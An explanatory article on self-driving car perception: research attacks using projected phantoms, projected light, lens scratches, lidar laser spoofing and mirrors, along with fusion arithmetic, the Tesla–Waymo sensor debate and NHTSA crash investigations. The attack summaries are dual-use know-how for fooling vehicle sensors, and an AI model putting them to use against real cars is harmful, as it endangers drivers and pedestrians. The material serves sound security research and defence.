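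A needless stop can also injure someone when no human is driving. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, recalled 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking after two motorcyclists were hurt in rear-end collisions. By the end of its investigation, NHTSA had counted four crashes and three injuries. In one incident, according to Zoox, another road user approached quickly from behind and moved across the lane, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. A phantom detector would not have helped, because the other road user was real.

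These crashes show why C_false should vary with the situation. If a motorcycle is following so closely that a needless stop would be 100 times as harmful as usual, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. The example's 2.6% probability of a pedestrian would then no longer justify an emergency stop, though slowing down gently would still be sensible.

### A committee of four networks

A car can also reduce needless stops while keeping a low threshold if it gets better evidence. Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, a system that uses only the camera, for this purpose. When a detector finds a traffic sign, GhostBusters passes different information about it to each of four small neural networks.

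| Network | Input | What can expose a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A place where no sign would stand, such as the middle of the road |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel | More light than a real sign gives off |
| Depth | Motion between video frames | A sign that shifts together with the wall behind it |

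A fifth network makes the decision. It receives the inner activations of the other four instead of a yes or no from each, so it can account for the strength of each piece of evidence.

The researchers trained GhostBusters on dashcam footage of real signs at night and of signs projected onto nine different surfaces. In the test, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign. One ordinary network trained for the same job caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to seven published sign detectors cut the average share of phantoms that got through from about 90% to less than 1%. The check takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign, so speed is not an obstacle.

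The committee also held up fairly well against eight known methods of attacking the networks directly. It was more accurate than any of its members alone, by more than 50% on average. An attacker has to deceive all the networks together, and a projector offers limited ways to do that. It can add light but cannot remove the texture of a brick wall, and the car's headlights wash out part of the projected image.

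However, the accuracy figures come from a narrow test. The training and test images came from the same collection, with the same nine surfaces, and all of them showed signs at night. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero wrong rejections would be compatible with an error rate of one in 1,700, and a car that ignored stop signs at that rate would be dangerous.

Some phantoms would be harder to catch. A billboard is smooth, so no bricks show through the image, and an electronic speed-limit panel also gives off light. Real and fake signs are both flat, so the depth network can only compare a sign's movement with that of the background. Depth should be much better evidence for a projected pedestrian, which lies flat on the road while a real person stands up from it. However, the published accuracy doesn't cover pedestrians, for whom a wrong rejection would do the most harm.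 All four networks also depend on one camera, so glare could make them fail together.

### Light that makes an object disappear

Projected light can also be used for a hiding attack. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes lighting an object in a way intended to make a depth network give it the same distance as the wall behind it.

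The method searches for the pattern by trial and error on the real object. A projector shines about 30 candidate patterns on it, a camera photographs each one, and the depth network processes the photographs. An algorithm then generates new candidates similar to those that brought the object's estimated depth closest to the background's. The algorithm needs only the network's output. Patterns optimized in a simulator worked much less well under the real projector, probably because the simulation did not reproduce the real lighting and surfaces closely enough.

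Parts of a locker and a gas stove, and almost all of a sofa, disappeared from an older network's depth map. With the small version of Depth Anything V2, the light removed about 69% of the depth difference between the locker and the background, and only the locker's edges still stood out.

These objects were in a model room at one-twelfth scale, and the light was plainly visible. The search against Depth Anything V2 ran for up to 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or more than 54,000 photographs, with both the object and the camera fixed. An attacker could not do this to a passing car, and would have to prepare the pattern on a copy of the scene and hope that it still worked from a moving viewpoint, as with sticker attacks. The experiment does show that projected light can remove an obstacle from a depth map as well as add one to an image. A low braking threshold does not protect against removal,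 because the evidence for the obstacle is gone.

### Scratched lenses

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes the camera, unlike the attacks so far, which change something in front of the car. It uses one or two fine scratches on the lens or its protective cover, which have almost no effect in most light. When light from a bright, compact source such as a headlight shines through the scratches, they scatter it into a long streak across the image, and a depth network then misestimates the distance of the vehicle beneath the streak.

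The attacker chooses only the angle and position of each scratch. The streak appears where the scratch's line, projected into the image, passes closest to the light. If the light is the other vehicle's headlight, the streak follows that vehicle from frame to frame, so a filter that looks for marks fixed in one place would miss it.

The researchers first added simulated streaks to recorded street scenes. The table gives the change in estimated distance at night, as a percentage of the true distance.

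| Depth network | Random scratches | Scratches designed to make vehicles seem closer | Scratches designed to make them seem farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The column for random scratches suggests that ordinary wear could shift estimated distances by several per cent, even without an attack. Networks that draw 3D boxes around vehicles were less sensitive, with average shifts of at most 8.5%.

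He and colleagues then engraved real acrylic and glass covers and filmed an SUV driving towards the camera. In the strongest daytime case, a vehicle that appeared 20 metres away with the clean camera appeared about 26 metres away with the scratched one. A car at 40 miles an hour needs about 23 metres to stop, so an error of that size can make it seem that there is room to stop when there isn't. At night, with the SUV's lights off, the same cover changed the average distance estimate by less than 2%.

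They also scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. The camera then reported a surface about 2 metres ahead, when the real one was 21 metres away. A car that relied on this measurement might well brake for an obstacle that wasn't there. The clean lens didn't prevent the error because stereo matching needs both images to be sound.

Software that removes flare from images reduced the error but risked erasing real parts of the scene. General image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. Retraining a network on scratched images did not help for long, because the researchers could design new scratches against the retrained version. They conclude that a car probably has to check the camera's optics directly.

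An attacker needs a few minutes alone with the car and a rough knowledge of its camera. The scratches work only for vehicles at about the distance and angle they were designed for, and if many other lights are in view, their streaks can cover the intended one. He and colleagues have not tested cameras mounted behind a windscreen, where many cars have their main forward cameras. The glass there is curved, coated and farther from the lens. In their calculations, increasing the scratch's distance from the lens from 13 to 20 millimetres shortened the streak by about a third.

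## What lidar and radar add, and how combined systems fail

Lidar and radar send out their own signals and time the echoes, so a picture on a wall cannot change the distance they measure. But each has weaknesses, and a car with several sensors needs a way to handle conflicting readings.

### How lidar measures distance

Lidar emits a short pulse of laser light and times its return. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, give the distance as

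d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo. The division by two is there because the light travels to the object and back. A wall 40 metres away returns the pulse after 267 nanoseconds, while real road 150 metres away would take 1,000. Paint can make the echo stronger or weaker, but it can't delay it. By repeating the measurement in many directions, a lidar builds up a point cloud, which is a set of 3D positions where something reflected the light.

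The formula works only if the pulse went straight out and straight back. Rough surfaces scatter light in all directions, so some of it returns. Mirrors, windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies can reflect the whole pulse in one direction. If none of it returns, the lidar records no point there, and software may treat the space as empty. If the pulse bounces off a mirror, hits something else and comes back the same way, the lidar measures the combined distance. If a mirror is 10 metres away and a parked car is 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar reports a car 15 metres away in the direction of the mirror.

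Rain and spray reflect part of each lidar pulse and weaken the rest, which is why the heavy artificial rain in Rober's test at first hid the mannequin from the sensor. Lidar can also miss thin objects because its beams spread apart with distance. Neighbouring beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a cable or a horizontal bar can fit between them.

### How radar measures distance and speed

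Radar uses the same formula with radio waves. It also measures speed, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo by

Δf = 2v / λ

where v is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength. Tesla's radar had a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, according to a post by Elon Musk that Fortune (2016) quotes. At a closing speed of 20 metres a second, the frequency rises by about 10,300 hertz. That is tiny compared with the signal's 77 billion hertz, but electronics can measure it easily.

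Radar's radio waves pass through rain with little loss and are hardly affected by paint, but they give a much blurrier picture than light does. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For an antenna 8 centimetres wide, that is 2.8 degrees, or about 7 metres at 150 metres, so a truck can blend into a sign above the road. The strength of an echo is also a poor guide to an object's size. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla said that the bottom of a soda can on the road "can appear to be a large and dangerous object".

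Radar has the most trouble with stationary objects, because a stopped truck approaches at the car's own speed, and so do signs, bridges and guardrails. According to Tesla, as reported by Just Auto, a sign on a rise in the road or a bridge where the road dips often looks like something the car is about to hit. A car that braked for every such echo would be unusable. Radar also measures speed only towards or away from the car, so a truck crossing at right angles gives the same speed reading as a parked one.

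### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot hit the trailer of a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car was travelling at 74 miles an hour and never braked. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

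The car had a forward radar with a specified range of 525 feet (160 metres), according to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017). A large trailer would probably have returned some echo, but the investigators found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The software may have discarded an echo from the truck, but this is unproven.

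The investigation did establish that a radar echo alone would not have been enough to trigger automatic braking. If the camera detected something in the car's path but could not classify it as a vehicle, the radar had to detect it too before the car would brake. NHTSA's *PE 16-007* (2017) describes a system that "requires agreement from both sensor systems". The camera software had learned to recognize vehicles from pictures of their rears, but the trailer was side-on. The radar was meant for traffic moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing. Both sensors were therefore weak in this situation, and because they had to agree, a failure by either one was enough to prevent braking.

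Tesla's next major update gave radar a larger role. To limit needless stops, the company planned a list of signs and bridges that look dangerous on radar but are not. Musk said the new version would "very likely" have prevented the death, Fortune (2016) reports. But in March 2019, before Tesla began to remove radar from its cars, a 2018 Model 3 collided with another tractor-trailer. One person died in that crash, at an intersection in Delray Beach, Florida, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The crash makes Musk's confidence look premature, though it doesn't show how the new software would have performed at Williston.

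### Three ways to combine sensors

The agreement rule at Williston is an example of sensor fusion. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) sort fusion designs by the stage at which they combine the sensor readings. The table applies this scheme to a car that has a camera and a lidar and is facing a painted wall.

| Design | What the software combines | What happens at the painted wall |
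|---|---|---|
| Early (data-level) | One sensor's readings, with information from the other added, such as lidar points labelled by the camera | A network receives upright points labelled "road" |
| Intermediate (feature-level) | The internal numbers that a network computes from each sensor | Learned weights settle the conflict, and no step reports it |
| Late (decision-level) | A finished list of objects from each sensor | A rule or another network chooses between "clear" and "obstacle" |

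Late fusion with written rules is the easiest to inspect. An engineer can read the rules and add a safety exception, such as braking for any large surface that the lidar measures in the lane. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, note that combining the data earlier can make detection more accurate, because the network can use details that a list of objects leaves out. Most recent research models fuse features for this reason. However, painted walls are so rare in training data that training doesn't ensure such a network will rely on the lidar when a painted wall is ahead.

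### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose that two channels each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's misses comes from a shared cause that defeats both at once. With p as the miss rate of one channel,

P(both miss) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

With β at one tenth, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so the shared cause accounts for almost all the joint misses.

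| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 obstacle in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

A third channel with the same vulnerability would leave the 10% row at about 1 in 10,000. To do better, engineers have to reduce the shared failures themselves or add a sensor that the shared cause doesn't affect. Which sensor that is depends on the situation:

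| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road painted on a wall | Easily misled | Measures the wall | Measures the wall, unless it is foam or something similar |
| Darkness | Weakened | Works normally | Works normally |
| Heavy rain or spray | Weakened | Weakened | Works almost normally |
| Mirror | Easily misled | Easily misled | Misled if the mirror also reflects radio waves |

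These figures assume that the car brakes when either channel detects an obstacle. Under that rule, it also brakes for false alarms from either channel. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 empty stretches of road, and a tenth of those alarms also have a shared cause. The next table covers 100 million stretches, of which 1,000 contain an obstacle.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | Needless stops |
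|---|---|---|
| Use one channel | 1 | 10,000 |
| Brake if either detects something | 0.1 | 19,000 |
| Brake only if both do | 1.9 | 1,000 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, as in the phantom example, the agreement rule does by far the least harm of the three. The either-channel rule does less harm than the agreement rule only if a miss is more than 10,000 times as bad. This helps to explain why Tesla required agreement in 2016, even though the rule nearly doubles the number of missed obstacles. If false alarms were 100 times rarer, though, braking when either channel detects an obstacle would do the least harm, so an accurate second sensor can justify this more cautious rule.

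### Musk's argument about sensor contention

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive asked why a car should not include lidar when a solid-state unit costs $500. Musk answered that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", Teslarati reports. Futurism quotes him asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

The arithmetic supports Musk in one case, when a car gains a sensor with many false alarms and brakes whenever either sensor detects something. Needless stops in the example then rise from 10,000 to 19,000, and some of them will injure people. If the car instead brakes only when both sensors detect something, it can miss a real obstacle, as happened in the Williston crash.

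But the car doesn't have to trust the same sensor every time, because it can weigh their readings with the odds rule from the first section. In that section's example, the lidar reading raised the chance of a wall from 1 in 10,000 to 50%. A radar echo from something stationary is weaker evidence, because signs and bridges produce such echoes too. If the echo is only three times as likely with a wall as without one, it raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000. If the car brakes at 1 in 1,000, it should stop for the lidar reading but not for the radar echo.

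If a car's software has accurate error rates for its sensors, an extra reading cannot make its performance worse on average, because the software can give that reading no weight. Musk's claim is wrong as a general statement about sensors. It can still be true of a particular car whose software has the wrong error rates or was trained on few examples of sensors disagreeing. Removing the second sensor from such a car would end the disagreements, but the camera's errors would remain and be harder to notice.

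Tesla's cars provide some evidence against Musk's claim. Dropping radar should have ended any needless braking caused by disagreement between radar and cameras, but some of the braking that NHTSA investigated coincided with that change.

### Fooling a fused system through its camera

Cheng and colleagues tested how models that fuse camera and lidar data respond when the camera image is misleading but the lidar data is accurate. They attacked six published models using recorded street scenes, altering only the images. They chose the camera because patterns for it are cheap to print and because fusion models usually depend more on lidar, which might make the camera seem a poor target.

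A pattern on a chosen object cut the camera-lidar models' average confidence in detecting it from 0.728 to 0.156, on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely changed their accuracy on other objects. In a camera-only model, confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095. The lidar therefore helped a little, but much less than an accurate distance measurement should have. The misleading camera signal spreads through the network and corrupts the features that the two sensors share.

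The researchers also tried a pattern on the road meant to hide nearby objects. It lowered one model's overall accuracy score from 0.824 to 0.353 and another's from 0.886 to 0.553, but hardly affected the other four. Changes anywhere in the image could disturb detection in those two models, while the others were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects. Two cars with the same sensors can therefore differ greatly in redundancy.

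For a more physical test, the team photographed pedestrians with a printed pattern and put the photographs into 30 recorded scenes with matching lidar data. Average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that accurate lidar data is not enough if the network gives it too little weight. A late rule that braked for the lidar's own detections would not have had this weakness. No car drove in the test, so it doesn't measure a crash rate.

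An attack can also hide an object from the lidar. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, traces how this can lead to a collision when the combined system relies mainly on lidar.

### An object hidden from both sensors

Cao and colleagues challenged the assumption that at least one sensor will be right. A sticker changes how an object looks but barely affects lidar, and a laser aimed at the lidar may not fool the camera. An object's shape affects both sensors, so the researchers computed small changes to the surfaces of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car so that neither the camera network nor the lidar network would detect the objects.

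They tested the objects by adding them digitally to 100 recorded street scenes for each combination of networks, using software from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no late-fusion rule could have recovered it from their outputs. The networks detected every ordinary version. They missed the altered cone and bench in every scene and the toy car in 91% to 97%. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone from both networks in only 8% of scenes.

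The physical evidence is more limited. In scans from a real vehicle's lidar, the network detected an altered cube in 1 of 108, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so it tested the camera and lidar together on a miniature road. Both networks missed a small printed copy of an altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19. In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the normal one.

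Although the attackers knew exactly which networks they were attacking, toy cars made for one combination of networks also fooled others about 75% of the time. This is a common-cause failure in the software. The lidar still received echoes from a solid object, but the network failed to recognize them as one. A simpler program that detects any cluster of points above the road could provide redundancy without another sensor, but it would also make the car stop for more harmless things.

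### Lasers aimed at a lidar

A lidar can also receive light that it did not send. In a spoofing attack, an attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to add false points or mask real ones. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that injecting false points requires precise aim and timing, which makes the attack hard to sustain against a moving vehicle. Until recently, researchers had tested spoofing on moving targets only at speeds up to 5 kilometres an hour.

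In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, in which they attacked a car's lidar from as far as 110 metres away while the car travelled at 60 kilometres an hour. The attack hid objects from the lidar at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, about its braking distance at that speed. A second version removed more than 96% of the points within its target area, even on one of the newer lidars that mark their own pulses so that they can reject others.

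In a separate test, a vehicle running Autoware failed to detect a mock car the size of an SUV and hit it. Sato and colleagues ran this hiding test at 5 kilometres an hour, at night on a private road, according to the project's web page. The high-speed result is therefore strong evidence about the lidar but weaker evidence about a complete car with working cameras.

Cameras can help most if the car notices that its lidar has failed. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, jamming usually causes abrupt changes in point density, which software can detect. The car could then slow down and give the lidar less weight. Recovering the lost scene is much harder, because jamming can turn the point cloud into nearly random noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research in which existing countermeasures still left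 pedestrians undetected.

Many driverless cars also use lidar to find their position on a map, and a false position can be as dangerous as a missed object. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that a laser pointed at the lidar caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three common positioning programs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to streets and indoor spaces with many landmarks, where earlier versions often failed. It also describes a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. This is good redundancy because the laser has no effect on inertial sensors. Inertial estimates drift over time, but they are accurate enough over short periods to reveal a sudden false movement.

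### Mirrors

A mirror can hide an object from lidar without a laser or electronics. Yahia and colleagues placed one between a parked test vehicle and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The vehicle's 128-channel lidar had detected the cone clearly. With the mirror in place, the cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four angles tested, and the road appeared clear. An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but the lidar would have detected the board as an obstacle.

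The researchers also used mirrors to create phantom objects. As the car approached at 8 kilometres an hour, a cluster of points appeared behind the mirror. With the largest mirror, the cluster was about the size and shape of a vehicle. In tests, such phantoms triggered emergency braking in a vehicle running Autoware. Pulse marking doesn't help because every echo comes from the lidar's own laser. Cameras may not be a reliable backup either, since a flat mirror can fool stereo and motion checks in the same way.

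*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against mirrors that fool lidar, using the same lidar's data to test for physical consistency. The software looks for large flat surfaces and then for points that appear to lie behind them. If a surface is opaque, a direct laser pulse cannot have reached those points, so they must be reflections. The software also checks brightness, because the light hits the mirror twice and dims each time. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light returns only 81% of what a direct echo would.

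On nine recordings of real mirror attacks, the filter removed 96.31% of the phantom vehicle's points and kept 99.99% of the other points. In a simulator, a vehicle without the filter stopped for the phantom and was rear-ended by a following car. With the filter, the vehicle did not stop for the phantom and was not hit. The filter takes 59 milliseconds per scan on average, fast enough for a lidar that scans ten times a second.

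The filter handles phantoms from flat mirrors, but not phantoms from curved mirrors or objects that are hidden, so it would not bring back the missing cone. Windows are harder to handle than mirrors because a laser pulse can pass through glass and return from a person on the other side. If the filter treated a shop window as opaque, it could discard the returns from someone about to walk out of the door.

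## The dispute over camera-only driving and the road record

Tesla's driverless taxis rely on cameras, while Waymo's combine cameras with lidar and radar. The companies disagree about how far software can make up for what a camera misses and whether extra sensors are worth their price.

### Tesla's argument

Tesla's case for camera-only driving starts from the premise that people drive by sight. Miller recounts that in 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, told an audience that they had driven there without "shooting lasers out of" their eyes. Human drivers prove that passive vision is enough for a human level of safety. But a camera-only car also needs cameras and a computer that can match eyes and a brain. Miller doubts that cameras can match eyes at night, because human eyes have rod cells for low light and cameras have nothing equivalent.

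Tesla's next premise is that camera images contain enough information for driving. Karpathy argued that engineers built roads, signs and traffic lights for human vision, so the information is visual. He is clearly right about traffic lights.

Glare is harder for Tesla to explain away. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a finished picture in which very bright areas have all turned white. Those readings could reveal a car in front of a low sun, unless the light has already pushed the sensor to its maximum reading. They would help much less in thick dust, which blocks light from the car ahead before it reaches the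 camera.

Tesla's public statements are bolder. Musk wrote in 2025 that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about fog, rain and direct sunlight. In 2026 the company wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA lists both statements among 15 examples in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) and asks Tesla whether each is accurate.

The last premise is that cheaper cars sell in larger numbers and record more unusual events, which Tesla can use to improve its software and sell still more cars. Miller reports that in 2019, sensors and computing added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a Tesla, while a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 worth. By mid-2026, Tesla had delivered 9.7 million vehicles and had 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions.

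Tesla has also written that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, so the fleet would need about 32 hours to match the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Tesla concluded in its post that FSD can therefore handle any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

This doesn't follow. A fleet that large will encounter almost every kind of event, but it records them with the same cameras. If dust hides a stopped car from the camera, the car is missing from the training video too. More video of dust would still be valuable because it can teach the network to recognize dust and slow down, but it can't teach the network to detect a car that isn't visible in the image at all.

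Musk's further claim, that extra sensors do harm by disagreeing with the cameras, holds only for software that weighs their readings badly.

### Waymo's argument

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued the opposite in an August 2026 talk at Y Combinator's Startup School. According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short*, Dolgov accepted that people drive with their eyes and called cameras a reasonable choice for matching human drivers or building a driver-assistance product. But he said that when the goal is a car much safer than a human driver, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

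Dolgov said that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to where a technology will end up.

An example with invented numbers shows how the safety of camera-only driving could reach a ceiling. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error per 100,000 miles through ordinary mistakes, and one per 10 million miles because the camera records nothing usable. These blind moments cause about 1% of the errors at first. If engineers then make ordinary mistakes 1,000 times rarer, or one per 100 million miles, the car still makes a dangerous error about every 9 million miles. About 90% of those errors come from the blind moments, which better image recognition cannot remove.

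The ceiling is this rigid only if the car keeps driving normally when it cannot see. A car that can see 30 metres ahead can stop within that distance from about 39 miles an hour, assuming hard braking at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. In thicker dust it could slow further or pull over, though stopping beside a fast road has its own dangers. Trips would take longer and the company would lose some business, but the car could remain fairly safe. Whether cameras can be enough therefore depends heavily on whether the car detects that its view has deteriorated.

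Dolgov's evidence included a dust storm in Phoenix, in which the camera image showed almost nothing while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a tree branch got stuck on a Waymo and the wipers couldn't remove it, but the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. These examples show what a second sensor can do, but they don't establish where the safety curve flattens, because Waymo chose them and they come without a failure rate. Waymo could provide much stronger evidence by running its software on the same recorded drives with and without lidar and publishing the errors of each version.

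Dolgov also said the sensors are "not backups to each other", since the car constantly combines their data into one view of its surroundings. A year earlier, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, had called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*).

The two descriptions are compatible. The lidar works alongside the camera rather than only as a backup, but it still provided redundancy when it alone detected the pedestrian in the dust, even though Waymo prefers another term.

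### What the extra sensors cost

Tesla's cost argument was much stronger in 2019 than it is now. Dolgov said that Waymo is on its sixth generation of hardware and that each generation drastically cut the price. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo car will soon cost around $60,000, and estimates that a camera-only car would be about $20,000 cheaper. That is hearsay from an outlet critical of Tesla, so it deserves some caution.

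If the $20,000 figure is right and a taxi lasts 300,000 miles, the extra sensors cost less than 7 cents a mile, which a taxi company can recover from fares. A private buyer would have to pay the full amount up front for a car that spends most of the day parked, so the sensors can be worth the cost in a driverless taxi but not in a family car.

Private cars don't need Waymo's full sensor set, and a single lidar has become cheap. 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, reports that most mainstream Chinese carmakers combine several kinds of sensor and include lidar as safety redundancy. It puts the price of a lidar on the order of a thousand yuan, or about $140, and says that cars in the 100,000-yuan class now carry one. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is a weak source for exact prices, but Uber's chief executive also mentioned a low price in 2025, $500 per unit. At such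 prices, the cost of the lidar itself is no longer a good reason to leave it out, although carmakers still have to pay for the software and testing needed to use it well.

Lidar doesn't guarantee better driving. In July 2025 the Chinese car-review site Dongchedi tested 36 cars with driver assistance on staged road hazards. According to press reports, the camera-only Teslas passed five of the six highway scenarios and did better than rivals with lidar.

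The trial is decent evidence that good software with cameras can beat worse software with more sensors, but much weaker evidence for ranking the cars. If results are independent, a car that would pass two-thirds of such scenarios in the long run has a 35% chance of passing at least five out of six and a 32% chance of passing three or fewer, so it could look excellent or mediocre by luck. The trial also compared cars from different makers, so it could not show how a Tesla with an added lidar would have done.

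### The US investigation of crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD on 17 October 2024. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. According to Miller, that crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

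On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of its process. The upgrade notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents. It thinks the true number of crashes may be higher because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

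NHTSA alleges that Tesla's "degradation detection system" fails to appropriately detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver. Tesla introduced the system when it began to drop radar in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

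Failing to notice poor visibility is dangerous because detecting nothing is good evidence of an empty road only if the camera would have detected an obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100 chance of a stopped car ahead. In clear weather the camera detects 99.9% of stopped cars, so detecting nothing lowers the chance to about 1 in 100,000. In glare it detects only 20%, so the chance falls only to 1 in 125. Software that mistakes glare for clear weather will underestimate the danger by a factor of about 800. At the braking threshold of roughly 1 in 1,000 from the phantom example, the car should continue in clear weather but slow down in glare.

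Radar could help here by detecting the vehicle ahead. If the camera did not detect it, the disagreement would suggest a problem with the camera's view.

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

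In its information request of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limitations of a camera-only system. NHTSA doesn't describe the document's contents, so it would be premature to treat the document as an admission. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Both changes appear to make the alert easier to miss.

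Another question is whether the changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility affected how often FSD detects real hazards. Phantoms involve the same trade-off between avoiding needless braking and detecting real hazards.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as open, and NHTSA's documents so far describe an alleged, unproven defect. The documents support Dolgov's claim that glare and dust defeat cameras on real roads, and suggest that a human supervisor does not always compensate for these failures. They are weaker evidence of a permanent limit on camera-only driving, since better detection of poor visibility might have prevented some of these crashes without any new sensor.

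A better alert would not be enough in a car without a driver. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. These cars have no permanent steering wheel or brake pedal. If a Cybercab's cameras can't see the road, the car has to detect this and slow down by itself.

### Crash rates of the driverless services

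Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company, counts 24 crashes without a monitor in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one per 83,000 miles. Another 19 crashes happened with a monitor on board. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports an earlier estimate by Electrek of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in the service's first months.

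Waymo publishes rates for its driverless cars through June 2026, along with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) separately studied Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and described the study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The IIHS rates in the table are calculated from its published totals and its finding that Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate.

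| Service and source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (Motorhead) | Nearly 2 million | Any reported crash | 12 | No comparable figure |
| Waymo (IIHS) | About 50 million | Crashes people would report to the police | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Waymo (Waymo) | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo (Waymo) | 271.3 million | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
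| Waymo (Waymo) | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

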